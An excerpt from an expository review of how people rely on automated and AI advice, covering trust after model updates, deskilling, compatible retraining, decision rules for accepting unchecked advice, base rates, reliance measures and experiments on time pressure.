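How long the bad period after an update lasts depends on how fast the user notices the change. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) reanalyses three experiments in which students classified ships with automated advice. After each ship, the students saw whether the advice had been correct and estimated the chance that the next advice would be correct. The reliability of the advice changed without warning. In one condition, it fell from 90 to 30 per cent for 40 ships and then recovered. On average, the students' estimates moved towards the true reliability, but they lagged behind it and never fully caught up. The most recent result had a large influence on the estimates.

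One of the models that Strickland and colleagues fitted to these judgements, the delta rule, shows how lag and sensitivity to recent results can go together. After each outcome $o_t$ (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), the person moves her estimate $\hat r_t$ part of the way towards it:

$$\hat r_{t+1} = \hat r_t + \alpha\,(o_t - \hat r_t)$$

Suppose a system's reliability drops from 90 to 30 per cent, and a person updates her estimate of it with a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.1. After ten results, her estimate is still about 51 per cent on average. With $\alpha = 0.3$ it has fallen to about 32 per cent, but a single unlucky error in a system that is working normally cuts her estimate from 90 to 63 per cent. No fixed learning rate lets her adapt quickly to a real change without overreacting to chance errors. She should weigh all her past experience equally if the system hasn't changed, but much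 of that experience is out of date if it has just changed, so knowing which is the case would help her a great deal.

People seem to react more slowly in other settings. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people worked with a simulated assistant that was right 30 per cent of the time at checking grammar, 60 per cent at planning travel and 90 per cent at answering questions about pictures. Participants' beliefs about its accuracy moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. For example, someone who starts at 70 per cent and holds that belief as firmly as if she had already seen ten results should drop to $7/11$, about 64 per cent, after one failure. Moving half as far would leave her at about 67 per cent.

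The average includes many estimates that didn't change at all. In a reanalysis of the same data, *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), the same researchers found that 67.3 per cent of the reported changes were exactly zero. The other changes were close in size to what Bayes' rule predicts. The researchers warn that an unchanged report doesn't prove an unchanged belief, since people may round their answers or not bother to move a slider by two points. In the ship experiments the slider's default was 50 per cent, so repeating an estimate generally took about as much effort as changing it. This may explain some of the difference between the studies.

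Beliefs also carried over from one task to the next. A person who finished one task believing the assistant was 10 points more accurate began the next about 3 points more optimistic. Biswas and colleagues treat completely resetting beliefs between tasks as the rational standard. That seems too strict, since a system's record on one task is some evidence about its general quality. But carryover is a danger when an update improves one function and damages another, because good experiences with the first may lead people to trust the second.

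When a system changes, people's trust ratings can adjust even less than their estimates of its accuracy. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (Holland and Neyedli, 2025), 80 people judged whether images contained more orange or more blue, with automated advice. Over 300 trials, the advice improved from 50 to 100 per cent reliable for half of them and deteriorated from 100 to 50 per cent for the other half. Everyone saw the correct answer after every trial, yet trust stayed roughly flat in both groups. People who began with reliable advice trusted it more throughout, even after it had become no better than chance.

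Participants' accuracy rose and fell with the accuracy of the advice, and more steeply in the group that started with reliable advice. This suggests that they kept following the advice as it got worse, which Holland and Neyedli call complacency. But the images were split 51 to 49 and hard to judge by eye, so following advice that was right 70 per cent of the time may well have been the best option. Following it would clearly have been a mistake only near the end.

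In an earlier experiment from the same university, participants' trust declined even while the advice improved from 50 to 100 per cent. Dalhousie University's *Most people dont trust automation* says that systems below about 70 per cent reliability typically keep losing trust. A developer may plan to release a mediocre system that improves as it learns on the job, but its users may have formed a low opinion of it by the time it becomes good.

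### Changes in the user's own skill

In the worked example, the user is right 80 per cent of the time when she overrides the model. If she gets out of practice and her accuracy falls to 60 per cent, the team's score with the old model drops from 980 to 960, though the model hasn't changed.

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software for spotting polyps. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. Each of the 19 doctors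 had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Three months is a surprisingly short time for experts to lose a skill. The study was observational, so the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed. Examinations done with the software in the later period found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, which is also below the rate before the software arrived, so either the software didn't help these doctors or something else had made adenomas harder to find. The doctors may also have kept their skill but searched less attentively once they were used to having help, which would have much the same effect on a patient examined when the software is switched off.

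Loss of skill is especially problematic in time-critical work, where a person may have to take over within seconds, with no time to practise. It is also hard to notice, because the team's results may look fine as long as the system works. An organisation can only find out how well its staff would manage without the system by occasionally measuring their performance without it.

### Managing a change

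Developers can train the new model to avoid breaking what worked. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty to the usual training loss $L$:

$$L_c = L + \lambda_c \cdot \mathbb{1}\big(h_1(x) = y\big)\cdot L$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 for examples that the old model got right and 0 for the rest, and $\lambda_c$ sets the size of the penalty. With $\lambda_c = 1$, a mistake on an example the old model got right is penalized twice as heavily as the same mistake elsewhere. On all three datasets, developers could gain a good deal of compatibility with little loss of performance, but further gains reduced performance more sharply. Training the new model to imitate the old one worked less well because it copied the old model's poorly calibrated probabilities. The penalty only protects cases that resemble the training examples, so it helps little with conditions nobody recorded.

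A developer can also run the new model silently beside the old one before anyone relies on it. If the answers are yes or no, the two models in the worked example disagree on 120 of the 1,000 cases, which are the 80 the new model corrects and the 40 it newly gets wrong. Reviewers can find every new error by checking only those 120.

Staged release gives the new model to a few users first and, unlike silent running, shows how people respond to it. If 4 per cent of cases are newly broken, a trial of 75 cases has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 cases, the same chance requires about 30,000 cases, so a small trial can miss rare dangers.

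Telling users about an update is easy, but a notice alone may not help them much. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, had 280 people correct the moves of a software agent that collected coloured balls on a grid. The agent then changed its behaviour, for better or worse, and most participants chose whether to keep the change. Some watched the old and new agents side by side on the grid they had just corrected, while others watched them on a grid where the two agents' scores differed most.

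When an update had made the agent worse overall, 72.7 per cent of the people who saw the largest difference chose correctly, compared with 42.0 per cent of those who saw the familiar grid. The second group did worse than chance, even though the researchers had told everyone that updates could do harm. Seeing an improvement in the familiar grid probably led people to assume the agent had improved everywhere. People also rated the familiar grid as better at showing what their feedback had done, so a designer who asks users which demonstration they prefer could choose the wrong one. A group that got only a text notice had its updates installed automatically, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would choose with a notice alone.

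To pick the most revealing scene, the developer must already know where the two versions differ, and users need time to watch it. A pilot could watch the comparison before a flight but not during an emergency. Bansal and colleagues add that frequent updates would require users to retrain constantly, and that developers often can't summarise the changes in terms a person would understand. Training people for particular failures has the same weakness, since what they learn may not apply to the next version.

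Regulators have a related problem when they approve a system that its maker intends to change. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. In its guidance, the agency asks the manufacturer to describe the planned modifications, explain how it will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make changes that follow it without a new application for each one. The plan should also cover how users will learn of a change.

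Such a plan depends on good tests. Under a rule that each new version must be at least as accurate as the last, the new model in the worked example would pass, even though it made the team perform worse. A manufacturer could also require a minimum compatibility score, or a trial with users who know the old version. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that the specifications of what a learned component assumes and provides should also have version numbers and change with the model. Otherwise an operator may be relying on a specification that describes an earlier version.

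Most of these methods need a finished new version to examine, and a system that learns during use doesn't have one. In the 2000s, NASA fitted a modified, piloted F-15 with a neural network that learned in flight, adjusting the controls so that the aircraft might stay controllable after damage. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007) report tests in which software simulated a jammed stabilator, a moving surface on the tail, while pilots tried to hold formation with another aircraft.

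With the network adapting, the aircraft's pitch response generally improved, but in roll the pilots encountered a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot's mistimed corrections make each swing larger. A pilot steers by anticipating how the aircraft will respond, which is harder while the response is still changing. NASA later flew simpler adaptive controllers on an F/A-18, partly because engineers can analyse them more thoroughly before flight.

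## When is it right to rely on a system that cannot be checked in time?

A person who gets advice from a learned system can accept it, decide quickly by herself, or check the advice before acting. Let $p$ be the chance that the system is right, $q$ the chance that her own quick judgement is right, and $r$ the chance that she is right after a check. An error costs $L$, and the delay from checking costs $c$ in the same units. The expected costs are

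$$\text{accept: } (1-p)L \qquad \text{decide alone: } (1-q)L \qquad \text{check: } (1-r)L + c$$

Accepting without a check is best when neither alternative is cheaper:

$$p \ge q \quad\text{and}\quad (r-p)L \le c$$

Suppose $p = 0.92$, $q = 0.80$, $r = 0.97$ and $L = 100$. The expected loss is 8 if she accepts the advice, 20 if she decides alone, and 3 plus the loss from delay if she checks. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if the delay adds no more than 5 to the loss. If it adds more, she should accept the advice.

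People seem to weigh effort against benefit, at least roughly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, reports that people accept wrong advice less often when a correct answer matters more to them. They are more careful about an email to their boss than about judging the mood of a tweet.

High stakes don't always justify a check, though. If $L$ rises to 1,000 and $c$ stays the same, a check is worth making as long as the delay causes no more than 50 units of loss. But in an emergency, delay often raises the chance of the loss that the check is meant to prevent. If checking adds a probability $\delta$ of acting too late, then $c$ is roughly $\delta L$, and $L$ cancels out of the second condition, leaving $r - p \le \delta$. A check that makes the decision 5 percentage points more accurate but adds a 10 per cent chance of acting too late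 is therefore a bad idea, however many lives are at stake.

The rule can also favour accepting advice from a poor system. If a system is right 60 per cent of the time, its user alone would be right 50 per cent of the time, and there is no time to check, she should accept its advice. The system's low accuracy may be a good reason not to put her in that position, but she should still accept the advice once she is in it.

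Nobody can do this arithmetic in the last 20 seconds before a collision. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) uses Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit's (1999) distinction between a first-order decision, such as which way to turn, and a second-order decision about how to make the first one. People often settle the second-order decision beforehand to make the later choice easier. The British rule on collision advisories settles it for pilots. An organisation can estimate $p$, $q$ and $r$ in trials, when it has time, and base a procedure on the results.

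### Knowing which cases are hard

The 92 per cent figure is an average and may conceal large differences. Suppose 90 per cent of cases are easy for the system and 10 per cent are hard, and it gets 98 per cent of the easy cases right but only 38 per cent of the hard ones. The average is then $0.9 \times 0.98 + 0.1 \times 0.38 = 0.92$, or 92 per cent. The user is right 80 per cent of the time on both kinds.

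If she always accepts, she scores 0.92. If she accepts only the easy cases and decides the hard ones herself, she scores

$$0.9 \times 0.98 + 0.1 \times 0.80 = 0.962$$

Someone who overrides the system in a random 10 per cent of cases relies on it just as often, but scores $0.9 \times 0.92 + 0.1 \times 0.80 = 0.908$, which is worse than the 0.92 from always accepting. So the gain comes from knowing which cases are hard, and a person can have the right average level of trust without knowing that.

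Knowing whether a case is easy or hard also changes how much a check is worth. If a check is right 97 per cent of the time on both kinds of case, it is worthless on the easy ones, because the system is already right more often than that. On the hard ones it is worth up to 17 units of delay, because the alternative is the user's own judgement, which is right 80 per cent of the time. A user who knows only the average accuracy would value the check at 5 units on every case.

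All this requires the errors to follow some pattern, like those of the imaginary self-driving system that failed only on winding roads. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) call such errors systematic in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. If all the errors are random, the best policy is to always follow whichever of the two is more accurate on average.

It also requires fairly good judgement. Each hard case that the user takes over gains 0.42 of a correct answer on average (0.80 instead of 0.38), while each easy case that she takes over by mistake loses 0.18. But easy cases are nine times as common. If she overrides the system on 80 per cent of the hard cases and 20 per cent of the easy ones, her score changes by

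$$0.1 \times 0.8 \times 0.42 - 0.9 \times 0.2 \times 0.18 \approx 0.001$$

She recognises most of the hard cases but still does barely better than someone who accepts everything. Whether a confidence score from the system can provide a better signal is a separate question.

### Base rates and false alarms

Averages also mislead people about alarms. When real dangers are rare, even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms, as in the invented example of a conflict alarm described earlier. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning et al., 2025) reports that this often surprises people, including doctors, because they neglect the base rate, or how common the danger is.

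The decision rule also depends on the base rate. For example, an invented program listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest, detecting 80 per cent of arrests and wrongly flagging 10 per cent of other calls. If 10 of 1,000 calls involve an arrest, the program flags 8 of those and 99 of the other 990. Its overall accuracy is about 90 per cent, but a flag is right only 8 times in 107, while the absence of a flag is right 99.8 per cent of the time. The $p$ in the decision rule must therefore be the chance that this particular output is right. If dispatchers run the program only on calls about someone who has collapsed, and 20 per cent of those are arrests, two flags in three are right.

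A flag that is usually wrong may still deserve a response. If $\pi$ is the chance that it is genuine, $M$ the cost of ignoring a real arrest and $F$ the cost of a needless response, the dispatcher should respond whenever

$$\pi M > (1-\pi)F$$

Since 8 of the 107 flags are genuine, she should respond if ignoring an arrest is more than about 12 times as bad as responding to a false alarm. It surely is if the response is a few instructions over the phone.

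False alarms still slow the response to real ones. A lower $p$ makes a check more attractive, so a dispatcher whose flags are mostly wrong has good reason to ask more questions first. She can't tell which flags are genuine, so if the questions take 30 seconds, all 8 patients whose arrests the program caught also wait 30 seconds. If most flags were genuine, she might start instructions at once.

People may also learn to ignore an alarm that is often wrong. An earlier warning would leave time for a check, but according to *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, it gives the threat more time to disappear and so increases the risk of a false alarm.

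The closest experimental evidence on speed comes from *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, which describes two laboratory experiments with road scenes. In the first, an early warning sound helped people find hazards about 400 milliseconds sooner, even when it was only 80 per cent reliable. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 11 metres in that time. In the second, where the errors included false alarms, the warnings gave no benefit at any level of reliability. Hazards were also more common in one experiment than in the other, so false alarms may not fully explain the different results. The experiments also did not show that people take longer to find hazards as false alarms become more frequent.

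Better detectors help less than one might expect when the danger is very rare, because most alarms can still be false. *Detecting Bioterror Attacks by Screening Blood Donors* calculates that a test that wrongly flags one clean donation in 10,000 would still produce 1,390 false alarms a year and only 3.7 true positives.

A learned system can also acquire a wrong base rate from its training data. Von Felten and colleagues had 46 people decide online whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, with advice from a model. One version had been trained on data in which dengue was far too common, and its advice made it harder for people to rely on the system appropriately. The model's bias and people's own neglect of base rates reinforced each other. The study was small, but the mechanism is plausible, because someone who already forgets that dengue is rare is unlikely to object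 when the system keeps suggesting it.

### Measures of reliance

To find out whether people rely on a system when they should, experimenters usually have them answer twice, once before seeing the advice and once after. Here are invented results for one person making 100 yes-or-no decisions:

| First answer | Advice | Cases | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 70 | 70 |
| wrong | right | 20 | 12 |
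| right | wrong | 5 | 3 |
| wrong | wrong | 5 | 0 |

She would score 75 alone, the system scores 90, and together they score 85. The common measures describe her as follows:

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | final answers that match the advice, out of all decisions | 89 of 100 |
| Switching | changes to match the advice, out of initial disagreements | 14 of 25 |
| Overreliance | wrong advice accepted, out of all wrong advice | 7 of 10 |
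| Underreliance | correct advice rejected, out of all correct advice | 8 of 90 |
| Relative AI reliance | switches to correct advice, out of cases where only the advice was right | 12 of 20 |
| Relative self-reliance | refusals of wrong advice, out of cases where only she was right | 3 of 5 |

For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far the person moves towards the advice:

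$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|\text{final} - \text{initial}|}{|\text{advice} - \text{initial}|}$$

If a dispatcher expects an ambulance to take 10 minutes, the system predicts 20, and she settles on 16, the weight is 0.6.

Agreement, switching and weight of advice measure how much people rely on a system, but not whether they are right to. Agreement is particularly misleading here, because she had already given 75 of the 89 matching answers before she saw the advice.

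Overreliance and underreliance do take correctness into account, but researchers count them differently. In 5 of the 7 cases of overreliance in the table, she was already wrong and the advice confirmed her answer. One formula that Raees and Papangelis list counts only right answers that the advice turned into wrong ones, and divides them by all initial disagreements. That gives 2 out of 25, so one article could report 8 per cent overreliance and another 70 per cent for the same person.

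Schemmer and colleagues leave out every case where the person's first answer matches the advice, because nobody can tell whether she relied on the advice or on herself. They call their two measures, shown in the last two rows of the table, *appropriateness of reliance*, and the ideal is 1 on both. They also propose a yes-or-no test: reliance is appropriate if the person and system together outperform each of them alone. The person in the example fails this test because she scores 85 with the system's help, while the system alone scores 90.

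The two measures don't show which kind of error matters more. She gets 60 per cent on both, but perfect AI reliance would gain her 8 correct answers and perfect self-reliance only 2. If she accepted all the AI's advice, her relative self-reliance would drop to zero, but her overall score would rise to 90.

In Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, about 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI system. One group also saw which words had influenced the system. That group's relative AI reliance was 38.87 per cent, against 29.59 per cent in the other group, but average trust ratings were almost identical, at 4.40 and 4.45 out of 7. The difference in reliance was only just statistically significant, but trust ratings alone would not have shown it.

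The study used reviews chosen so that the advice was right only half the time, while people alone were right about 55 per cent of the time. By the rule above, someone who couldn't tell good advice from bad should have ignored all of it, yet the paper interprets the low figures as substantial underreliance.

These measures are hard to use in time-critical work because they require people to answer once before they see the advice. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a procedure with two or more steps. A pilot with 20 seconds can't record her own decision, read the advisory and then reconsider, and asking her to do so in a simulator would change the task. Experimenters can instead estimate unaided accuracy from separate trials without advice, but then they can't tell what the advice changed in any particular case. Almost all of the experiments also used lay people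 or online workers.

### Two ways to lose

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance, accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, mixes up two problems. A person may follow the system too often or too rarely overall, or she may follow it in the wrong cases. They define her reliance level as the probability that she chooses the system's answer when it differs from her own:

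$$\gamma = \Pr\left[a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}\right]$$

Here $a$ is her final choice, $y^{AI}$ is the system's recommendation and $y^H$ is her own answer. Her score is then compared with the scores of an ideal reasoner who sees the same information and must pick one of the two answers.

In the example, the baseline $R_\varnothing$ is 90, the score from always following the better of the two. Suppose the information on the screen is enough for the ideal reasoner to tell which answer is right whenever the two disagree. The benchmark $R$ is then 95, since both answers are wrong in the remaining 5 cases. The user's score $B$ is 85. She followed the system in 14 of the 25 disagreements, so $\gamma = 0.56$, while the ideal reasoner would follow it in 20, a rate of 0.8.

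Next, restrict the ideal reasoner to following the system 14 times. It would choose 14 of the 20 cases where the system was right and score $70 + 14 + 5 = 89$, which Guo and colleagues write as $R^m$. The shortfall then splits in two:

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{R - R_\varnothing} = \frac{6}{5} \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{R - R_\varnothing} = \frac{4}{5}$$

She loses 6 correct answers by following the system too rarely and 4 by following it in the wrong cases. By this measure she underrelies on the system, even though she accepted 70 per cent of its wrong advice. Guo and colleagues found similar contradictions in published research. Teams did worse than the system alone, which suggests underreliance, but the researchers blamed people for accepting wrong advice.

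They then reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with advice from a system about as accurate as they were. People did better with the advice than either they or the system did alone. The experimenters suspected that adding explanations hadn't helped further because people relied on the system too much. Guo and colleagues agree that people followed it too often, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, as in the example with easy and hard cases.

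Their main estimate of the ideal reasoner's score is an upper bound. It treats the recorded outcomes as fully predictable, so it may overstate how well anyone could have done. They report reaching the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate.

The two losses need different remedies, especially when time is short. If people follow a system too rarely, an organisation can tell them how accurate it is, or require them to follow it, well before an emergency. If they follow it in the wrong cases, they need a way to identify those cases during the emergency, or a rule based on conditions they can recognise quickly, such as fog.

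### Doubts about trust as a goal

Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, but Benk and Sokol object that researchers measure trust calibration and appropriate reliance in largely the same way. Some studies measure both by how often people follow a system's predictions.

*Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) defines the distance from perfect trust calibration as the reward a team lost compared with the best possible decisions, and explicitly uses reliance as a stand-in for trust. This distance is a sensible measure of performance, but it reveals little about anyone's trust. For the person in the example, with one point per correct answer, the distance is 15. Five of those points come from cases where she and the system agreed on the wrong answer, so she had nobody better to trust. A pilot who distrusts a correct advisory but obeys it because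 the law requires her to would have a distance of zero, which counts as perfect calibration.

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that scores the user's trust and the system's trustworthiness from 0 to 1 and intervenes when the scores differ too much. The trust score combines users' ratings with whether they accept the system's output, with acceptance given about 85 per cent of the weight. After 15 sessions, the designers concluded that comparing two single numbers was the wrong criterion, partly because the trustworthiness score started from a general benchmark rather than evidence about the task at hand. The comparison also misses poor resolution, as with the driver whose trust matched her car's average performance but barely fell in fog.

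The objection is right about measurement. A high trust rating is weak evidence that people will act well, so for time-critical work it is better to measure what they do when the system is right and they are wrong, and when the system is wrong and they are right. Trust can still be a useful concept because it may help explain why people rely on a system. A designer who wants to change their behaviour needs to know whether they disbelieve the advice or are too busy to read it.

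Benk and Sokol argue more broadly that calibrated trust makes sense only for "small-world" problems, where people know the options, the possible outcomes and what counts as a correct answer. They imagine a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail with a thunderstorm approaching. A program correctly identifies the left path as shorter and recommends it. But the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips in the rain and injures her head. Her trust in the program's answer was justified, but it didn't help because the shortest path was the wrong thing to look for. Benk and Sokol make the same criticism of Guo and colleagues' framework, which assumes that someone has already settled what the decision is about.

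The same point applies to the rule at the start of this section. An organisation that measures $p$ as the share of correct route lengths will get a high number that has little to do with whether hikers come home safely. It should measure how often following the advice turns out well, which is harder and, for some decisions, impossible.

Collision avoidance comes close to a small world, since the manoeuvres are few and everyone agrees on the goal, but emergency dispatch often does not. A program may correctly identify the nearest ambulance when the dispatcher needs to decide whether to send the last one available or hold it for a more serious call. Benk and Sokol want people and systems to work out such questions together during the decision, but a dispatcher with a caller on the line has no time for that. Her service has to decide beforehand which calls justify sending the last ambulance,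 and test the program against that policy.

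## How does time pressure change people's reliance on AI advice?

Time pressure could make people rely on AI advice more, because they stop checking it, or less, because reading it takes time they could spend on the problem itself.

Whether time pressure makes people rely on advice more or less should depend partly on how long the advice takes to read. Suppose an airport screener needs 8 seconds to inspect an X-ray of a bag, and a long queue cuts her time per bag from 15 seconds to 6. If the advice is a red or green light, she still sees it but can't finish her inspection, so the light will probably count for more. If the advice is a paragraph that takes 5 seconds to read, she no longer has time to both read it and inspect the bag, and she may well ignore the paragraph.

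Anchoring is another reason to expect people to rely more on AI advice under time pressure. People often start from the first answer they see, called an anchor, and then adjust away from it with some effort. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, suggest that an AI's recommendation works as an anchor and that hurried people stop adjusting too soon.

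Relying more on AI advice under time pressure can be reasonable. By the rule in the previous section, a person who has no time to check should go with whichever is more likely to be right, the system or herself. Haste usually makes her less accurate without changing the system's accuracy. A sensible person would therefore follow advice more often in a hurry, and would accept more wrong advice as a result.

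### When haste improves performance

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had people look for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid. People with less time depended on the aid more, which improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and reduced it when its reliability was low.

Some invented numbers make the reason clear. An operator is right 70 per cent of the time by herself, and haste raises the share of cases in which she goes with the aid from 60 to 80 per cent. If the aid is right 95 per cent of the time, her score rises from $0.6 \times 95 + 0.4 \times 70 = 85$ to 90. If it is right 60 per cent of the time, her score falls from 64 to 62. (This assumes that she is no better at picking her moments in one case than in the other.)

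Tunstall and Rice (2013), in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, describe earlier work in which operators with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, they complied with it and did as well or better. Tunstall and Rice then varied how hard the targets were to find, and found that time pressure helped less when the targets were easy. In the example, an operator who was right 93 per cent of the time on her own would gain only 0.4 points from the same shift towards the better aid.

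Rice and colleagues suggest that time pressure might stop people from underusing highly reliable aids. But haste also impairs people's own judgement, and a rule requiring them to follow the aid would avoid that harm.

Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey (2022) found no benefit from time pressure in two laboratory experiments on luggage screening. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray, and worked alone, with a highly reliable aid or with a less reliable one. In the first experiment, the advice came before their own inspection, and time pressure worsened performance with or without the aid. In the second, the advice came afterwards, and time pressure worsened performance only for people working alone. In both experiments, people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone would have. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, cite this work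 as a case where people relied less on automation when time was short.

An earlier experiment from the same laboratory, reported in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021), gave 45 novices either 5 or 10 seconds to search each X-ray for weapons. They had to uncover each picture bit by bit with a mouse, and for half the trials they had an aid that was right 85 per cent of the time. The 5-second group detected weapons less well and, when a bag contained no weapon, uncovered less of the picture before deciding. The aid didn't make up for the lack of time and made performance slightly worse overall, which the researchers attributed to its moderate reliability.

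People can also use a system more without letting it make the decision. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, 2009), participants matched missiles to missions with a planning program. They used the program significantly more often under time pressure, but how they solved the problem didn't change significantly.

### Logic puzzles against the clock

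Swaroop and colleagues asked lay people online to prescribe medicines to sick aliens. For each alien, participants used a list of symptoms and a set of logical rules to work out which of several medicines fitted best. The best medicine scored 1, one that worked less well scored 0.5, and a wrong one scored 0. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a weaker one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent, so its average score was 0.70. It also gave a short reason that participants could check against the rules.

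In the main experiment, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes, and about half of them saw timers. One timer counted down from a recommended 60 seconds per puzzle, but people could take longer. At zero it turned red and continued into negative numbers.

| Group | Score without / with timers | Seconds per puzzle without / with timers | Overreliance without / with timers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.66 / 0.51 | 86 / 44 | – |
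| Advice first | 0.77 / 0.74 | 76 / 41 | 0.41 / 0.59 |
| Advice after a first answer | 0.79 / 0.76 | 79 / 55 | 0.36 / 0.44 |

Overreliance here is the share of flawed recommendations that participants accepted. Under time pressure, it rose significantly among people who saw the advice first, and only marginally among those who had to answer before seeing it.

The rise in overreliance looks worse than it was, because people had good reason to rely on the AI more. Without advice, the timers lowered people's scores by 15 points out of 100, so the AI's lead over an unaided person grew from 4 points to 19. People who relied on it more still scored slightly above the AI alone. Overreliance, as measured, also includes accepting a medicine that works but isn't the best available, which is often reasonable in a hurry.

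Hurried people also work faster when they see advice first. At the average speeds in the table, they would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes and score roughly 22 points, compared with about 22 aliens and roughly 17 points if they had to answer first. Showing advice first is better if waiting harms patients, but it could be worse if a wrong medicine does more harm than no medicine.

An earlier experiment with 159 people gave a less clear result. Participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Overreliance on advice shown first rose from 0.51 to 0.56 with timers, but the increase wasn't significant. People who started without timers sped up when the timers appeared and stayed fast after they were removed, which made the two conditions harder to compare. Staff who learn to use a system during busy shifts may also keep their hurried habits in quiet ones, though the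 experiment followed people only for minutes.

Swaroop and colleagues found that people's tendency to overrely on AI advice was fairly stable. They split participants into those who overrelied more and those who overrelied less, and a person's group in the first half of the session predicted their group in the second. Under time pressure, the participants who overrelied more scored about 55 per cent on hard puzzles when they saw the advice before answering, and about 70 per cent when they had to answer before seeing it. On easy puzzles, they were just as accurate with advice first, and faster. The other participants were about equally accurate on hard puzzles either way, and faster with advice first.

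This suggests making only habitual overreliers answer before seeing the AI's advice, and only on hard cases. But the analysis was exploratory, and the approach would require knowing in advance which cases were hard. Personality questionnaires didn't significantly predict who would overrely, so an employer would have to identify those people by watching them work, perhaps in a simulator with some deliberately wrong advice.

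### Pathologists with ten seconds

Rosbach and colleagues ran one of the few such experiments with experts. They asked 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Each person judged 20 images alone, then judged them again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. A 10-second countdown ran for half the images in each round. The AI was a real detection program that was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

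The AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points with no countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one.

The researchers measured reliance with a version of the weight of advice that always lies between 0 and 1:

$$\frac{|\text{final} - \text{initial}|}{|\text{final} - \text{advice}| + |\text{final} - \text{initial}|}$$

The countdown probably increased reliance on the AI's advice, but only slightly. The average weight given to the advice rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it ($p = 0.017$). If an expert's own estimate was 30 per cent and the AI's was 50, the increase would move her final answer from 39.6 to 40.8 per cent.

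Part of the increase may also come from how reliance was measured. Suppose an expert first estimates 40 per cent, the AI's estimate is 60, and she ignores it but happens to answer 45 the second time. The formula still gives $5/(15+5) = 0.25$. Estimates made two weeks apart will differ somewhat anyway, and if haste makes them less consistent, the measure will rise without any extra reliance. However, a regression that accounts for the direction of each change gave a similar result, with the weight on the AI's estimate rising from 0.41 to 0.48.

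Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often wrong advice led experts to abandon a correct judgement. Laboratories need at least 25 per cent tumour cells for one kind of DNA test, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the correct side of that threshold. Wrong advice had this effect in 19 of 280 cases without the countdown and 19 of 280 with it, or about 7 per cent each time. With so few cases, the study could have missed a difference of about 4 percentage points in either direction.

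In these 38 cases, the average error was 27.8 points under the countdown, compared with 19.4 in the other condition. The researchers infer that time pressure makes such mistakes more severe, but each condition had only 19 cases, and the difference is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Each step up a four-step scale of experience, from under 5 years to over 15, was associated with a drop of 0.06 in the weight they gave its advice, about the same size as the increase under the countdown. People who felt more confident in their unaided estimates also relied on the AI slightly less. These are correlations, and only two of the 28 experts had less than 5 years' experience.

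### Urgency, mental load and first impressions

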